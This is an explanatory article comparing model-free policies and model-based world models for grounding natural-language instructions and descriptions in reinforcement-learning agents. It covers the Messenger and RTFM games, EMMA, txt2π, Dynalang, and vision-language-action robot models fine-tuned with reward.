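# Model-free and model-based approaches to grounding natural language instructions in reinforcement-learning agents

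## Instructions, policies and world models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In language-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives text, such as an order ("go to the door") or the rules of a game it has never played. The text helps only if the agent can connect the words to what it observes, what it can do and what earns reward. Researchers call this connection grounding. The agents discussed here have to learn it, rather than rely on a programmer's handwritten dictionary from words to objects.

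Reinforcement-learning agents learn to ground language instructions in two broad ways. A model-free agent learns to map words and observations directly to actions. A model-based agent learns to predict what will happen next, using the words as evidence, and chooses its actions based on those predictions. Both approaches appear in work on small simulated games and in robotics, where some developers train large networks to output motor commands directly and others also train them to generate video of the predicted future.

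### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, and Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, give a version with language. At each step the environment is in some state s, and the agent picks an action a from a fixed set. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function r(s, a) gives a number, which can be negative. A text l accompanies the state. The agent needs a policy, a rule for choosing a from s and l, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

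r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

The sum runs to the end of the episode. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count more than late reward.

The text l matters because T and r can change between episodes even when the starting state looks the same. An agent that ignores l has to choose actions based on an average over all the environments it might be in.

A robot with a camera never sees the full state. For that case Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, replaces s with the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The two approaches then look like this, with h in place of s where necessary:

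- Model-free: learn π(a | s, l), the probability of choosing each action given the state and the text.
- Model-based: learn p(s′, r | s, a, l), the probability of each next state and reward given the state, the action and the text, and derive behaviour from that.

A model-free learner tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher reward. Many such learners also estimate a value, the total reward to expect from a given state. This estimate predicts a single number rather than what the environment will do, and Zhu counts value learning as model-free. With or without a value estimate, the agent's only evidence about what a word means is whether acting on it raised the reward.

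A model-based learner fits p to recorded transitions. Every step provides a training target, the state that came next, even when there is no reward. The agent can use the model to choose actions in two main ways. It can compare candidate action sequences in the model before each real action, or it can train a policy on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states and rewards that the model generates in place of the environment. The resulting policy π(a | s, l) is much like a model-free agent's and differs only in the experience used to train it.

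Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language-Guided World Models* that using a model helps when conditions change. Suppose a robot has a separate policy for each of m household tasks, and the floor becomes slippery. A model-based robot can update its one model of how things move and re-optimise all m policies on rollouts from it, while a model-free robot has to collect fresh data for every task. This saves data but not computation, since the m policies still need re-optimising. The comparison also favours the model-based side a little, because a direct policy that takes text as input might respond well to "the floor is slippery" with no new data, if its training had taught it what slipperiness means for each task. Whether training on reward teaches this is an empirical question, and much of the research on it uses one small game.

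### The Messenger game

*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduced Messenger, a game in which the agent is a courier on a 10 by 10 grid. In the version used as the example here, three other entities share the grid. One holds a message, one is the goal to which the agent must bring it, and one is an enemy. Each entity has one of three movement types: it chases the agent, flees from it or stands still. On each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, and it interacts with an entity by entering its cell. Picking up the message gives a reward of 0.5 and delivering it gives 1, so a won game yields 1.5 before discounting. Touching the enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, gives a reward of -1 and ends the game.

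There are twelve kinds of entity, and their roles change between games. Two games can look identical and differ in which entity is the enemy. Three entities can take three roles in six ways, so if the roles were assigned at random, an agent that could not read would win at most one game in six. It would score −0.5 on average by touching entities in random order, which is worse than the 0 it would get if it managed to avoid them all.

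What settles the roles is a manual with one sentence per entity. An example from Zhang and colleagues comes to this in paraphrase:

> The ferry coming towards you is a dangerous enemy. The plane that is running away has the secret papers. The researcher stays put and is the all-important goal.

Part of the agent's task is to learn which words in the manual refer to which symbols in the grid, since no key links them. It has to discover, for example, that one symbol is the plane and that "jet" and "airliner" both refer to it. Hanjie and colleagues collected 5,316 descriptions from crowd workers, so roles and movements are also worded in many ways.

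An agent could eventually work out what many of the symbols mean by counting which words appear with them. Hanjie and colleagues partly prevented this. In the training games, some entities, such as the mage, the orb and the sword, only appear with each other, so the word "mage" occurs exactly as often alongside the orb's symbol as alongside the mage's own. To tell them apart, the agent has to walk up to one of them, receive the message, and connect that event with the sentence describing the mage as the one with the message.

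The agent must also work out how to act on these roles. The manual contains no instruction to visit the plane before the researcher. That order follows from the rules, which are the same in every game and which the agent has to learn from its rewards. The movement words also matter, because the agent must cut off a fleeing plane and keep moving when a ferry chases it.

The hardest version of the game has five entities and six sentences, one of which describes an entity that is absent. Two entities, one the goal and the other an enemy, can share a symbol and a name, so that only their movement distinguishes them. The agent then has to watch several frames before it can match sentences to symbols.

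The two approaches use the sentence about the plane differently. A direct policy has to learn from it that moving towards the plane is good as long as the agent is not yet carrying the message. A world model has to learn that the plane will probably be farther away on the next step, and that contact with it gives a reward of 0.5, removes the plane from the grid and changes the agent's symbol. The policy has less to learn, and what it learns is closer to what the agent needs, but most steps in Messenger yield no reward. The world model's predictions can be partly checked against the next frame.

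### Instructions and descriptions

The Messenger manual contains descriptions rather than instructions. An instruction specifies what the agent should do, whereas a description gives information about the environment's state or behavior, from which the agent must infer what to do. Formally, the instruction "go to the door" specifies the reward but not the transitions. A description can concern the transitions ("this button turns on the TV") or a part of the state that the agent cannot currently see, such as which room a bottle is in.

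Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, consider the remark "I put the bowls away". An agent that is cleaning up should move on to the next chore, while one that is serving dinner should fetch the bowls. In both cases, the remark implies that the bowls are in the cabinet. They therefore expect an agent to learn such language more easily by predicting observations than by predicting actions. The argument is much weaker for an instruction such as "pick up the blue block", whose words are closely tied to the action. Hanjie and colleagues see this close tie as a risk, because an agent that learns only from instructions may acquire a grounding that fits its training tasks and little else.

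Orders and descriptions overlap somewhat. "The researcher is the goal" is phrased as a description, but it specifies which event earns reward, much as an order would. An agent can also treat an order as a kind of description. In the agent that Lin and colleagues built, the words "get the bottle" lead the world model to predict a reward when the agent picks up the bottle, so orders need no separate channel.

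### Three kinds of language-conditioned world model

The term "world model" has several meanings, even in work that doesn't involve language. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often use it for a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, while others use it for many kinds of general-purpose simulators. Language adds further ambiguity because text can play three different roles in such a model.

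In Zhang and colleagues' models, the text describes the environment's dynamics. Each model, p(s′, r, d | h, l), predicts the next state s′, the reward r and whether the game has ended, d, from the manual l and the history h, which includes the action just taken. It learns from recorded games, each paired with its manual. The manual stays fixed throughout an episode, and the model does not predict it. If someone changes "fleeing" to "chasing" in the manual's sentence about the plane, the model should simulate a plane that comes closer.

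Dynalang, an agent developed by Lin and colleagues, treats text as part of its observations. At each step it receives an image and a single token (a word or a piece of one), and its world model learns to predict a compressed representation of the next image and token, given the agent's actions. The text can arrive at any step and be about any subject. The model can also generate text. After an episode in which the agent had seen plates on the kitchen counter, the model was given the prefix "the plates are in the" and predicted "kitchen". The agent can also read a manual one token at a time, and Lin and colleagues tested it on Messenger, among other games.

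Text can also select which future the model generates. Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, built a system called UniPi around a video generator of the form

p(future frames | current frame, l)

where l is a task description such as an order to put a red block beside a cyan one. The output is a short film of the task in progress. A separate, small network called an inverse dynamics model then estimates which actions would lead from each frame to the next. There is no reward function, because the text takes over the job of specifying the goal, and the generator has no action among its inputs.

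Suppose a generator of this kind received the opening grid of a Messenger game and the words "deliver the message". It could produce a video of a courier fetching the message and delivering it, but it could not show what would happen if the courier stepped left first, because it does not take individual actions as input. Zhu notes that such models average over whatever behaviour their training data contain, which limits their use for planning. However, *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) treats an instruction as the most abstract kind of action that a world model can take as input, useful for high-level visual planning but only weakly tied to precise control. On that view, one could compare a video for "go left first" with a video for "go right first", though presumably only if the training captions were that detailed.

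### How the labels apply to robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers first train most VLAs by imitation, so the network learns to give high probability to the actions that human demonstrators took. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) writes the trained model as a policy that produces a block of upcoming actions from the history and a task context. This is the direct policy of the formal problem, except that it produces several actions at a time.

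"Model-free" is strictly a reinforcement-learning term, and imitation uses no reward. VLAs still count as model-free here because an ordinary VLA has no component that predicts the future. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also excludes purely reactive VLAs from its definition of a world model. Yu (2026) points out in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that "vision-language-action" describes an interface without specifying the training objective, so a developer could add future prediction to a VLA, which would then no longer be model-free in this sense.

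A world action model, or WAM, is a robot policy that learns to predict both future observations and actions. Its target is the joint probability of the next observation o′ and the action a, which Zhu splits in two ways:

p(o′, a | h, l) = π(a | h, l) × p(o′ | h, a, l)

p(o′, a | h, l) = p(o′ | h, l) × p(a | h, o′, l)

The upper line contains a policy and a model that takes an action as input. The lower line describes generating a future and then finding an action to fit it, as UniPi does. The two products are equal, but learning the factors in the lower line does not automatically give a network those in the upper line.

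In a hypothetical example, a demonstrator at a junction goes left nine times in ten and stays safe, and goes right one time in ten and runs into the enemy. A WAM that learns from these demonstrations predicts a safe future with probability 0.9 and a collision with probability 0.1, and it pairs "left" with safety and "right" with collision. If it samples a future and then the matching action, it goes right one time in ten, as does a direct policy trained on the same data. A model-based agent would run both actions through its model and go left every time.

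Yu proves in general that, with perfect learning from the same demonstrations, the WAM and the direct policy end up with the same action probabilities. The proof ignores the limits of finite data, so video prediction may still help in practice. The WAM also sometimes contains the missing knowledge, but the standard way of running it does not include the calculation that would recover it. In the example, dividing the joint probability of "right, then collision" by the probability of "right" gives 1, which is the answer a planner needs. This works as long as the demonstrator sometimes took the action in question and no hidden factor influenced both the choice and the outcome.

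A WAM is therefore only partly model-based. It predicts a future, but it often cannot predict what would happen if it took different actions. This limitation comes from common designs and is not inevitable. In *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a single system, OneWM, on a mixture of examples. In some it received the true actions and had to predict the video that followed, and in others it had to generate the actions as well. OneWM can predict the consequences of actions that a user specifies, but when it controls a robot, it still generates its actions directly, without comparing alternatives.

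## The case for mapping language directly to actions

Training a direct policy on reward or demonstrations directly adjusts π(a | s, l), the function that chooses the agent's actions. A world model is instead trained on prediction error, so it can get better at predicting frames without getting better at the few predictions on which a decision depends. In RTFM, a game described below, monsters step towards the player 60% of the time and otherwise move at random. A world model has to represent all the places a monster might go, while a policy only has to learn to keep the player away from monsters until the player has the right weapon.

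Supporters also point out that an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward tends to pick actions its model overrates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and the model's estimates are off by random amounts. The highest estimate will almost certainly be above 0, and the agent will choose that action because of the error. A direct policy gets its reward from the environment, so it has no learned model with errors to exploit. It also takes little compute to run, since it needs roughly one pass through a network per decision and doesn't generate possible futures to compare.

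The obvious difficulty is how such an agent comes to know what any word means.

### How reward links a word to an action

Most direct policies that learn from reward use some form of policy gradient. After the agent takes action a, the update to the network's parameters θ is

θ ← θ + α A ∇ log π(a | s, l)

where α is a step size and A is the advantage, the amount by which the outcome beat the agent's expectation. The gradient points in the direction that makes a more likely given this state and this text. If A is negative, the update makes a less likely.

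In a toy example, an agent sees a red object and a blue object, hears either "red" or "blue", and walks to one of them. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The agent keeps a score W(word, colour) for each of the four pairings, all 0 at first, and turns the two relevant scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The agent first hears "red", walks to the red object (probability 0.5) and earns 1. With α = 1, the update raises W("red", red) to 0.5 and lowers W("red", blue) to −0.5. The scores for "blue" are still 0. The next time the agent hears "red", it goes to the red object with probability 0.73, although nobody has told it what the word means.

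The example works because each pair of word and colour has its own score. If the agent instead added separate scores for the word and the colour, the word would add the same amount to both objects and wouldn't affect which one the agent chose. A network therefore needs a way for words to multiply or select visual features, and much of the early research was about how to build this in.

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, used an explicit multiplication. Their agent moved through rooms in the 3D game Doom, with instructions such as "Go to the green torch". A convolutional network turned each image into 64 feature maps, grids that show where in the picture some visual feature appears. A second network turned the instruction into 64 numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplied each map by its number:

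M = σ(W x_L + b) ⊙ x_I

Here x_L encodes the instruction, x_I is the stack of feature maps, σ squashes each number into the range 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies every cell of a map by that map's number. The instruction thus sets a gate for each feature map. After training, gate 18 opened for instructions about armour and gate 36 for instructions about pillars.

Each episode contained five objects and ended when the agent touched one or after 30 steps. The agent trained on 55 instructions and was tested on 15 others that paired attributes and objects in new ways. Chaplot and colleagues compared a gated network with one of nearly the same size that concatenated the image and text features. The table gives success rates after reinforcement learning.

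| Starting positions | Joined, known instructions | Joined, new instructions | Gated, known instructions | Gated, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in fixed places, in view | 100% | 80% | 100% | 81% |
| Objects in random places, in view | 80% | 54% | 89% | 75% |
| Agent and objects in random places | 24% | 12% | 83% | 73% |

In the hardest setting, the joined network did little better than an agent that touches one of the five objects at random. Layers above the join could in principle have learned the missing multiplication, but did not in the available training.

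The same gated network did worse when it learned by imitation, succeeding at best 36% of the time on known instructions in the hardest setting. The demonstrator was a program that read the target's position from the game engine. It turned straight towards objects that the learner could not yet see, so the learner often could not tell the correct action from its own view. Training with rewards avoided this problem because the agent learned to look around first.

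Learning from reward was much harder in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017). The agent had separate modules for vision, language, combining the two, and action, and it learned by an actor-critic method, a policy gradient with a learned value estimate. In the first experiment, it stood in a room with two objects, read one of 59 words, and received a reward of 1 or −1 for its choice. Trained on reward alone, it showed no learning after millions of episodes.

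The agent learned once it was given prediction tasks in addition to the reward. It predicted the next frame from the current frame and its action, and guessed the instruction's words from what it saw. The version that learned fastest also predicted rewards and replayed old experience to improve its value estimate. The resulting agent could follow instructions that combined a colour and a shape it had never seen paired, and it applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly. It didn't use these predictions to choose actions, but next-frame prediction is a small world model, so the successful agent was not strictly a direct policy. Its success is better evidence for predictive training than for reward. The Doom agent did learn from reward alone, perhaps because its episodes were ten times shorter and it saw the consequences of its choices sooner.

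### Reading about new rules: RTFM

Instructions like these leave the rules of the world fixed. A common doubt is whether direct policies can cope when the rules change and only a piece of text describes the change. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) tested this with a game called Read to Fight Monsters.

The player receives a goal, such as defeating the Order of the Forest, and a document that lists facts about the world in random order. These might include that goblins, jaguars and lynxes belong to the Order, and that fanatical and shimmering weapons beat fire monsters. The grid contains two monsters, a fire goblin and a poison bat, and two weapons, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. To win, the player has to work out that the goblin is the target, that the sword will beat it, and that the bat and the hammer are distractions, then fetch the sword and attack the goblin.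 The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a small penalty per step in training.

Team membership and weapon effects change in every episode. Zhong and colleagues split the possible worlds so that no assignment of monster, team, weapon type and element occurred in both training and test. Memorising "fanatical beats fire" during training would therefore not help an agent in a test world.

Their network, txt2π, passes information between text and image in both directions. Its basic layer computes

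V_vis = ReLU((1 + γ_text) ∗ Conv(X_vis) + β_text)

V_text = ReLU((1 + Γ_vis) ∗ (W x_text + b) + B_vis)

and adds the two results. X_vis holds the features of the grid and x_text those of the text, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network calculates γ_text and β_text from the text, and they rescale and shift the visual features, much as the Doom agent's gates did. It calculates Γ_vis and B_vis from the grid, and they do the same to the text features in each cell.

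The network has five such layers. Before each one, it also processes the document again using attention, a weighted average that favours relevant words, with weights set by the previous layer's summary of the grid. This allows a chain of look-ups. Attention based on the goal selects the clause about the Order, the grid shows that the goblin is the member present and that it is a fire monster, and a later layer can then select the clause about fire. The attention weights of trained agents roughly match this sequence, and attention based on the goal consistently favours the clause that names the team.

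In the simplest version, monsters stand still and each team has one member. The win rates were as follows.

| Network | Training worlds | New rules, same grid size | New rules, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network with text | 24% | 25% | 13% |
| Text modulates vision only | 49% | 49% | 32% |
| txt2π | 84% | 83% | 66% |

A player that picks its weapon and monster at random wins one game in four, about the same as the plain network. A player that finds the right monster but picks either weapon wins half, and Zhong and colleagues found that their weaker networks settled into this strategy. Only txt2π won well over half its games, and its win rate hardly changed when the rules changed. It had learned to act on whatever the document stated, without a model of what the sword would do to the goblin. This shows that a direct policy can adapt to new dynamics by reading.

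Results on the full game, which adds moving monsters, larger teams and more varied sentences, are less encouraging. Human players win it consistently, but txt2π won 23% of games when trained on it from scratch. Zhong and colleagues then trained txt2π on four versions of increasing difficulty, for 250 million frames in total, and it won 65% of games in training and 55% under new rules. The five runs varied widely around the average (a standard deviation of 22 points), so in some runs the agent probably used the text to choose both monster and weapon, and in others only the monster.

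RTFM also makes one part of grounding easy because each cell of the grid contains words. A goblin on the board is represented by the word "goblin", so the network can match it to the same word in the document.

### How EMMA matches entities to sentences

The Messenger game removed that help by using arbitrary symbols. Hanjie and colleagues built a direct policy for it called EMMA, short for Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention. A pretrained language model, BERT, first turns each word of a sentence z into a vector t_i. BERT's parameters stay fixed. EMMA then computes two summaries of the sentence, a key and a value:

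k_z = Σ α_i (W_k t_i + b_k), with α = softmax(u_k · t_i)

v_z = Σ β_i (W_v t_i + b_v), with β = softmax(u_v · t_i)

The weights α and β let the two summaries draw on different words. The key can concentrate on the name ("plane") and the value on the role and movement ("secret papers", "running away"). Each symbol e in the grid has a learned query vector q_e, which EMMA compares with every key:

x_e = Σ γ_j v_j, with γ = softmax(q_e · k_j / √d)

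where d is the length of the vectors. EMMA puts x_e in the grid where the symbol was. A convolutional network reads the last three grids, which lets it see movement, and outputs probabilities for the five moves.

To follow one symbol through these steps, take the manual from the previous section, set d = 4, and suppose training is fairly far along. The four numbers in each value vector stand for "has the message", "is an enemy", "is the goal" and "moves away" (negative for approaching). Real vectors are longer and not so tidy. The plane's symbol attends to the three sentences like this:

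| Sentence about | q · k | Divided by √d | Weight γ | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 1, 0, −1) |
| the plane | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| the researcher | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

The weighted sum is x = (0.844, 0.114, 0.042, 0.730). The policy network's input therefore indicates that something at the plane's position very probably has the message and is moving away, but not that it is a plane. This is the main strength of the design, because the network only has to learn how to treat message-holders, enemies and goals, and what it learns then applies to whichever entity fills each role.

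Reward can also improve the matching. Suppose the agent moves to the plane and earns more than it expected. Let g be the change in x that would make this move more likely, here (1, −1, 0, 0), since the policy approaches message-holders and avoids enemies. The policy gradient then changes the score of sentence j (the third column of the table) in proportion to

γ_j g · (v_j − x)

This comes to +0.23 for the plane's sentence, −0.20 for the ferry's and −0.03 for the researcher's. The plane's symbol will now attend more to its own sentence, although nothing in the training data links the two.

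The calculation assumes that the values already carry some meaning and that the policy already responds correctly to message-holders. Neither is true at the start of training, and each depends on the other to develop. EMMA could not learn both from scratch in the version of Messenger described in the previous section, where some entities move and a random agent wins 2.1% of games. It first had to train on an easier version, where the entities stay still, each is two steps away from the agent, and a single contact decides the game. After that, it won 95% of its training games with moving entities and most games with unseen role assignments.

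### Vision-language-action models

EMMA and txt2π learned nearly everything about their worlds from reward. Since 2025, most work on direct policies has concerned robots and has started from networks pretrained on a large part of the web. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) defines a vision-language-action model (VLA) as one that takes most of its parameters from a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has learned to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Developers add an action head that turns the model's internal features into motor commands, usually for a block of consecutive actions called an action chunk.

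RT-2, the first VLA, had no separate head. It divided each dimension of movement into bins and gave each bin a text token, so the robot's next action came out like the next word of a sentence. Kadam and Parsa describe flow matching as the current default in leading systems. In training, the developer takes a demonstrated chunk x₀ and a random noise vector x₁ of the same size, mixes them,

x_t = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₀

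and trains the head to output x₁ − x₀, the direction from the demonstration to the noise. To act, the head starts from fresh noise and follows its own output backwards in a few small steps until it arrives at a chunk. Strictly speaking, such a VLA makes several passes through its action head for each chunk, though no candidate futures are involved.

In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran more than 500 controlled experiments that give an idea of which parts matter. They started from a small model in the style of RT-2 and tested it on one suite of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows instructions to move household objects. The model succeeded 19.8% of the time. A separate two-layer action head raised this to 30.2%, a twelve-layer head to 64.4%, and predicting eight actions at once to 74.6%. Predicting continuous numbers directly instead of using bins brought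 it to 85.4%. These changes improved how the model turned what it already represented into movement, without adding to its knowledge of language.

The demonstrations come mostly from people controlling robots by hand. RT-1, a 2022 forerunner of vision-language-action models (VLAs), was trained on about 130,000 episodes, and π0, a flow-matching VLA, on about 10,000 hours. Collecting more demonstrations is expensive, and a robot trained only by imitation does not learn which of its own behaviors lead to failure.

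### Fine-tuning with reward and no world model

Developers have therefore brought reward back as a last stage of training. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, took a VLA that outputs action tokens and let it practise in simulators. An attempt earns 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The robot makes a group of attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt i has the advantage

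A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

so that no value estimate is necessary. With eight attempts and two successes, every action in the successful attempts gets an advantage of 1.73 and every action in the failed ones −0.58. The policy-gradient update then works as before, with a limit on how far one update can change the probability of an action.

On LIBERO-Long, a suite of longer tasks, a model that had seen one demonstration per task succeeded about 17% of the time. Practice raised this to 91.7%, above the 86.5% of a model that had imitated the full set of demonstrations. On RoboTwin 2.0, a harder benchmark with two-armed robots, practice raised success from 38.3% to 68.8%. In one task, the demonstrations showed the robot grasping a can to move it next to a pot. The reward depended only on the result, and after practice the robot pushed the can there instead.

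Flow-matching VLAs needed an extra step because a policy gradient requires the probability of the chosen action. A flow head turns a given noise vector into a chunk of actions deterministically, and the chunk's probability is hard to calculate. One solution in *π_RL* (2025) is to add a little random noise at every step of the head's refinement during training. Each step then becomes a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean, so its probability is easy to compute. The noise can be switched off when the robot is deployed.

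Wang, Wang and Zhu (2026) refined this method in *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies*. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. Their version gives more weight to successes on tasks that the robot usually fails, puts positive and negative advantages on the same scale, and occasionally retrains the flow so that the probability calculation stays accurate. They applied it to π0.5, the successor of π0, and measured success over 10,000 simulated episodes per benchmark.

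| Benchmark | Imitation only | With the *π_RL* method | With the refined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 77.1% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| ManiSkill (contact-rich handling of varied objects) | 40.1% | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| MetaWorld (fifty kinds of task) | 43.8% | 70.7% | 73.4% |
| CALVIN (chains of instructions) | 61.3% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

The LIBERO row exaggerates how much reward contributes. *Q-VGM* (2026), which trains the flow using a learned estimate of each action's value, also reaches 98.4% on LIBERO, but it reports 96.9% for a π0.5 trained only by imitating the full set of demonstrations. More demonstrations could therefore have produced most of the gain from 77.1%, and reward mainly made them unnecessary.

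Wang and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot arm, which had to put a toy carrot on a plate. They built a copy of the scene in a simulator, trained π0.5 on 20 simulated demonstrations and then let it practise there. The model trained only on the demonstrations never completed the task on the real arm. The standard method succeeded in 32 of 100 trials, and a version with some of the refinements succeeded in 43.

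This experiment qualifies the claim that direct policies have no model error to exploit. The robot had no learned world model, but it practised in a simulator that people had built from photographs and measurements, and any mistake in the simulated friction or lighting could mislead it just as an error in a learned model could. The claim holds fully only for practice in the real world. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that uses real-world practice. It learns from demonstrations, a robot's own attempts and human corrections, and uses a value estimate to tell better actions from worse ones. On its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the robot's output per hour and roughly halved its failures.

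### Is reward too thin a signal?

Opponents of direct policies object that reward contains too little information to teach the meaning of words. An episode that ends in success or failure provides at most one bit, regardless of the number of steps or the length of the text. Li and colleagues' method spreads that bit evenly over every action in the attempt, helpful or not. If all eight attempts fail, the advantages are all 0 and the robot learns nothing. Demonstrations provide more information because they supply a target at every step. *BabyAI* (2018), a platform for measuring how much data instruction-following agents need, favours imitation on the grounds that it yields more learning per unit of human input. But a demonstration still shows only what to do, and the learner has to guess which words were the reason for each action.

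The early experiments largely support the objection. Hermann and colleagues' agent learned no words from reward alone. EMMA won only 22% of its training games in the hardest version of Messenger, where it has to tell two identical symbols apart by how they move. A version given the correct match between sentences and entities won 85%. Reward was therefore enough for learning to play, but not for learning what the sentences referred to.

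Defenders of VLAs accept much of this but reply that reward no longer has to teach an agent what words mean. A vision-language model has been trained on enormous numbers of pictures with text, and it can tell a carrot from a plate before it ever controls a robot. Wu and colleagues found that stronger vision-language models generally made better robot policies. An earlier study had found no such pattern, which Wu and colleagues attribute to that study's small action head. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also supports the defenders' view, combining a strong vision-language model with a very simple action head and performing well on several benchmarks. Wang and colleagues left the vision-language model unchanged during practice and updated only the action head and the value estimate, so the robot was not learning what words mean from scratch. Its success on ManiSkill still more than doubled.

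Hermann and colleagues' results already supported this reply. Their agent learned new words much faster if it already knew a few, and they concluded that much of the early training had gone into learning to see and move rather than into learning language. An agent that starts with good vision can use its few bits of reward more efficiently.

The reply is convincing for the names and visible properties of common things, but weaker elsewhere. Training a new action head can damage the vision-language model's knowledge if developers take no precautions. In tests of π0.5, web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Pretraining also cannot supply facts specific to the current environment. EMMA used a pretrained language model, BERT, which could represent "jet" and "airliner" as similar words but could not identify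 which symbol on the grid was the plane or what role the plane had in that game. For that kind of language, a direct policy still needs reward or demonstrations to learn how a sentence should change its actions.

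## The case for learning to predict from language first

An agent told that "the plane that is running away has the secret papers" can expect some observations more than others, but the sentence doesn't determine its next move. Lin and colleagues base their case for world models on this. In their view, language helps an agent predict what it will observe ("the book is in the bedroom"), how things behave ("wrenches can be used to tighten nuts") and, in the case of instructions, what will earn reward. They therefore train a model to make these predictions and a separate policy to choose actions, which learns from experience the model simulates. An agent that hears about the book and later sees it in the bedroom can learn what "book" refers to, even if none of its tasks involves books.

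### Counting the training signals

Supporters of this approach say that prediction gives an agent a more frequent learning signal than reward does. Nguyen and Lee limit a game of Messenger with moving entities to 32 steps. If the agent delivers the message on the 32nd step, it receives 0.5 for picking up the message, 1 for delivering it, and 0 on each of the other 30 steps. No game with three entities has more than two non-zero rewards, because only picking up the message and the contact that ends the game produce any.

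The world model that Zhang and colleagues trained on this game represents each entity by its symbol, row and column, and also predicts the reward and whether the game has ended. With three entities, the model has 11 prediction targets per step (nine for the entities, one for the reward and one for the ending), or 352 over the whole game.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of prediction. The model learns about a word from a prediction target only if the word improves the prediction. An entity's symbol stays the same from step to step, so it is trivial to predict. After a few frames, the plane's past movement may predict its next move about as well as the manual does, and from then on the manual's sentence adds little. The model has the fewest chances to learn words for roles, because it can check who has the message only when the agent touches someone, which happens at most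 twice per game. Each contact does provide more than a reward value, since the message-holder disappears and the agent's symbol changes. Prediction therefore provides much more evidence than reward about names and movements, but only a little more about roles.

### Training in imagination

Dynalang, the agent that Lin and colleagues built, takes most of its machinery from an algorithm with no language component. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced this algorithm, DreamerV3. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, which keeps a memory h and a compressed code z for the current observation x. At each step it computes

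h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

The function f updates the memory h_t with the previous code and action. The dynamics predictor p then estimates the new code before the observation arrives, and the encoder q computes the actual code z_t from the observation. Other networks use h_t and z_t to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the observation.

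The model imagines rollouts without observations by using its prediction ẑ_t in place of the code z_t. Each rollout is a sequence of memories and codes, so the model doesn't have to generate images. An actor network chooses the actions in these rollouts, and a critic network estimates the value of each state. In the real environment, the actor picks each action directly, without looking ahead.

DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms on more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum of easier tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents a later version that obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded data.

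### How Dynalang works

Dynalang receives one text token with each image, so a sentence takes several steps to arrive, and the agent can keep moving in the meantime. If nobody is speaking, the token is blank. The words don't have to match the image that arrives with them, because the agent's memory can hold them until they become relevant. In Messenger, the agent reads the whole manual one token at a time before the game begins.

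Lin and colleagues gave DreamerV3's encoder a second input for the token and its decoder a second output. They trained the world model to minimise the sum of six terms.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Squared error of the reconstructed image | 1 |
| Language | Error in recovering the current token | 1 |
| Reward | Error of the predicted reward | 1 |
| Continuation | Error in predicting whether the episode continues | 1 |
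| Future prediction | Distance from the guess ẑ_t to the actual code z_t, adjusting the guess | 0.5 |
| Regulariser | The same distance, adjusting the code | 0.1 |

The image, language, reward and continuation terms make the code informative. The future-prediction term trains the model to anticipate the next code, and the regulariser trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to anticipate. On its own, the regulariser could make codes predictable by removing the information in them. To prevent this, the future-prediction term and the regulariser both stop having any effect once the distance they measure is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

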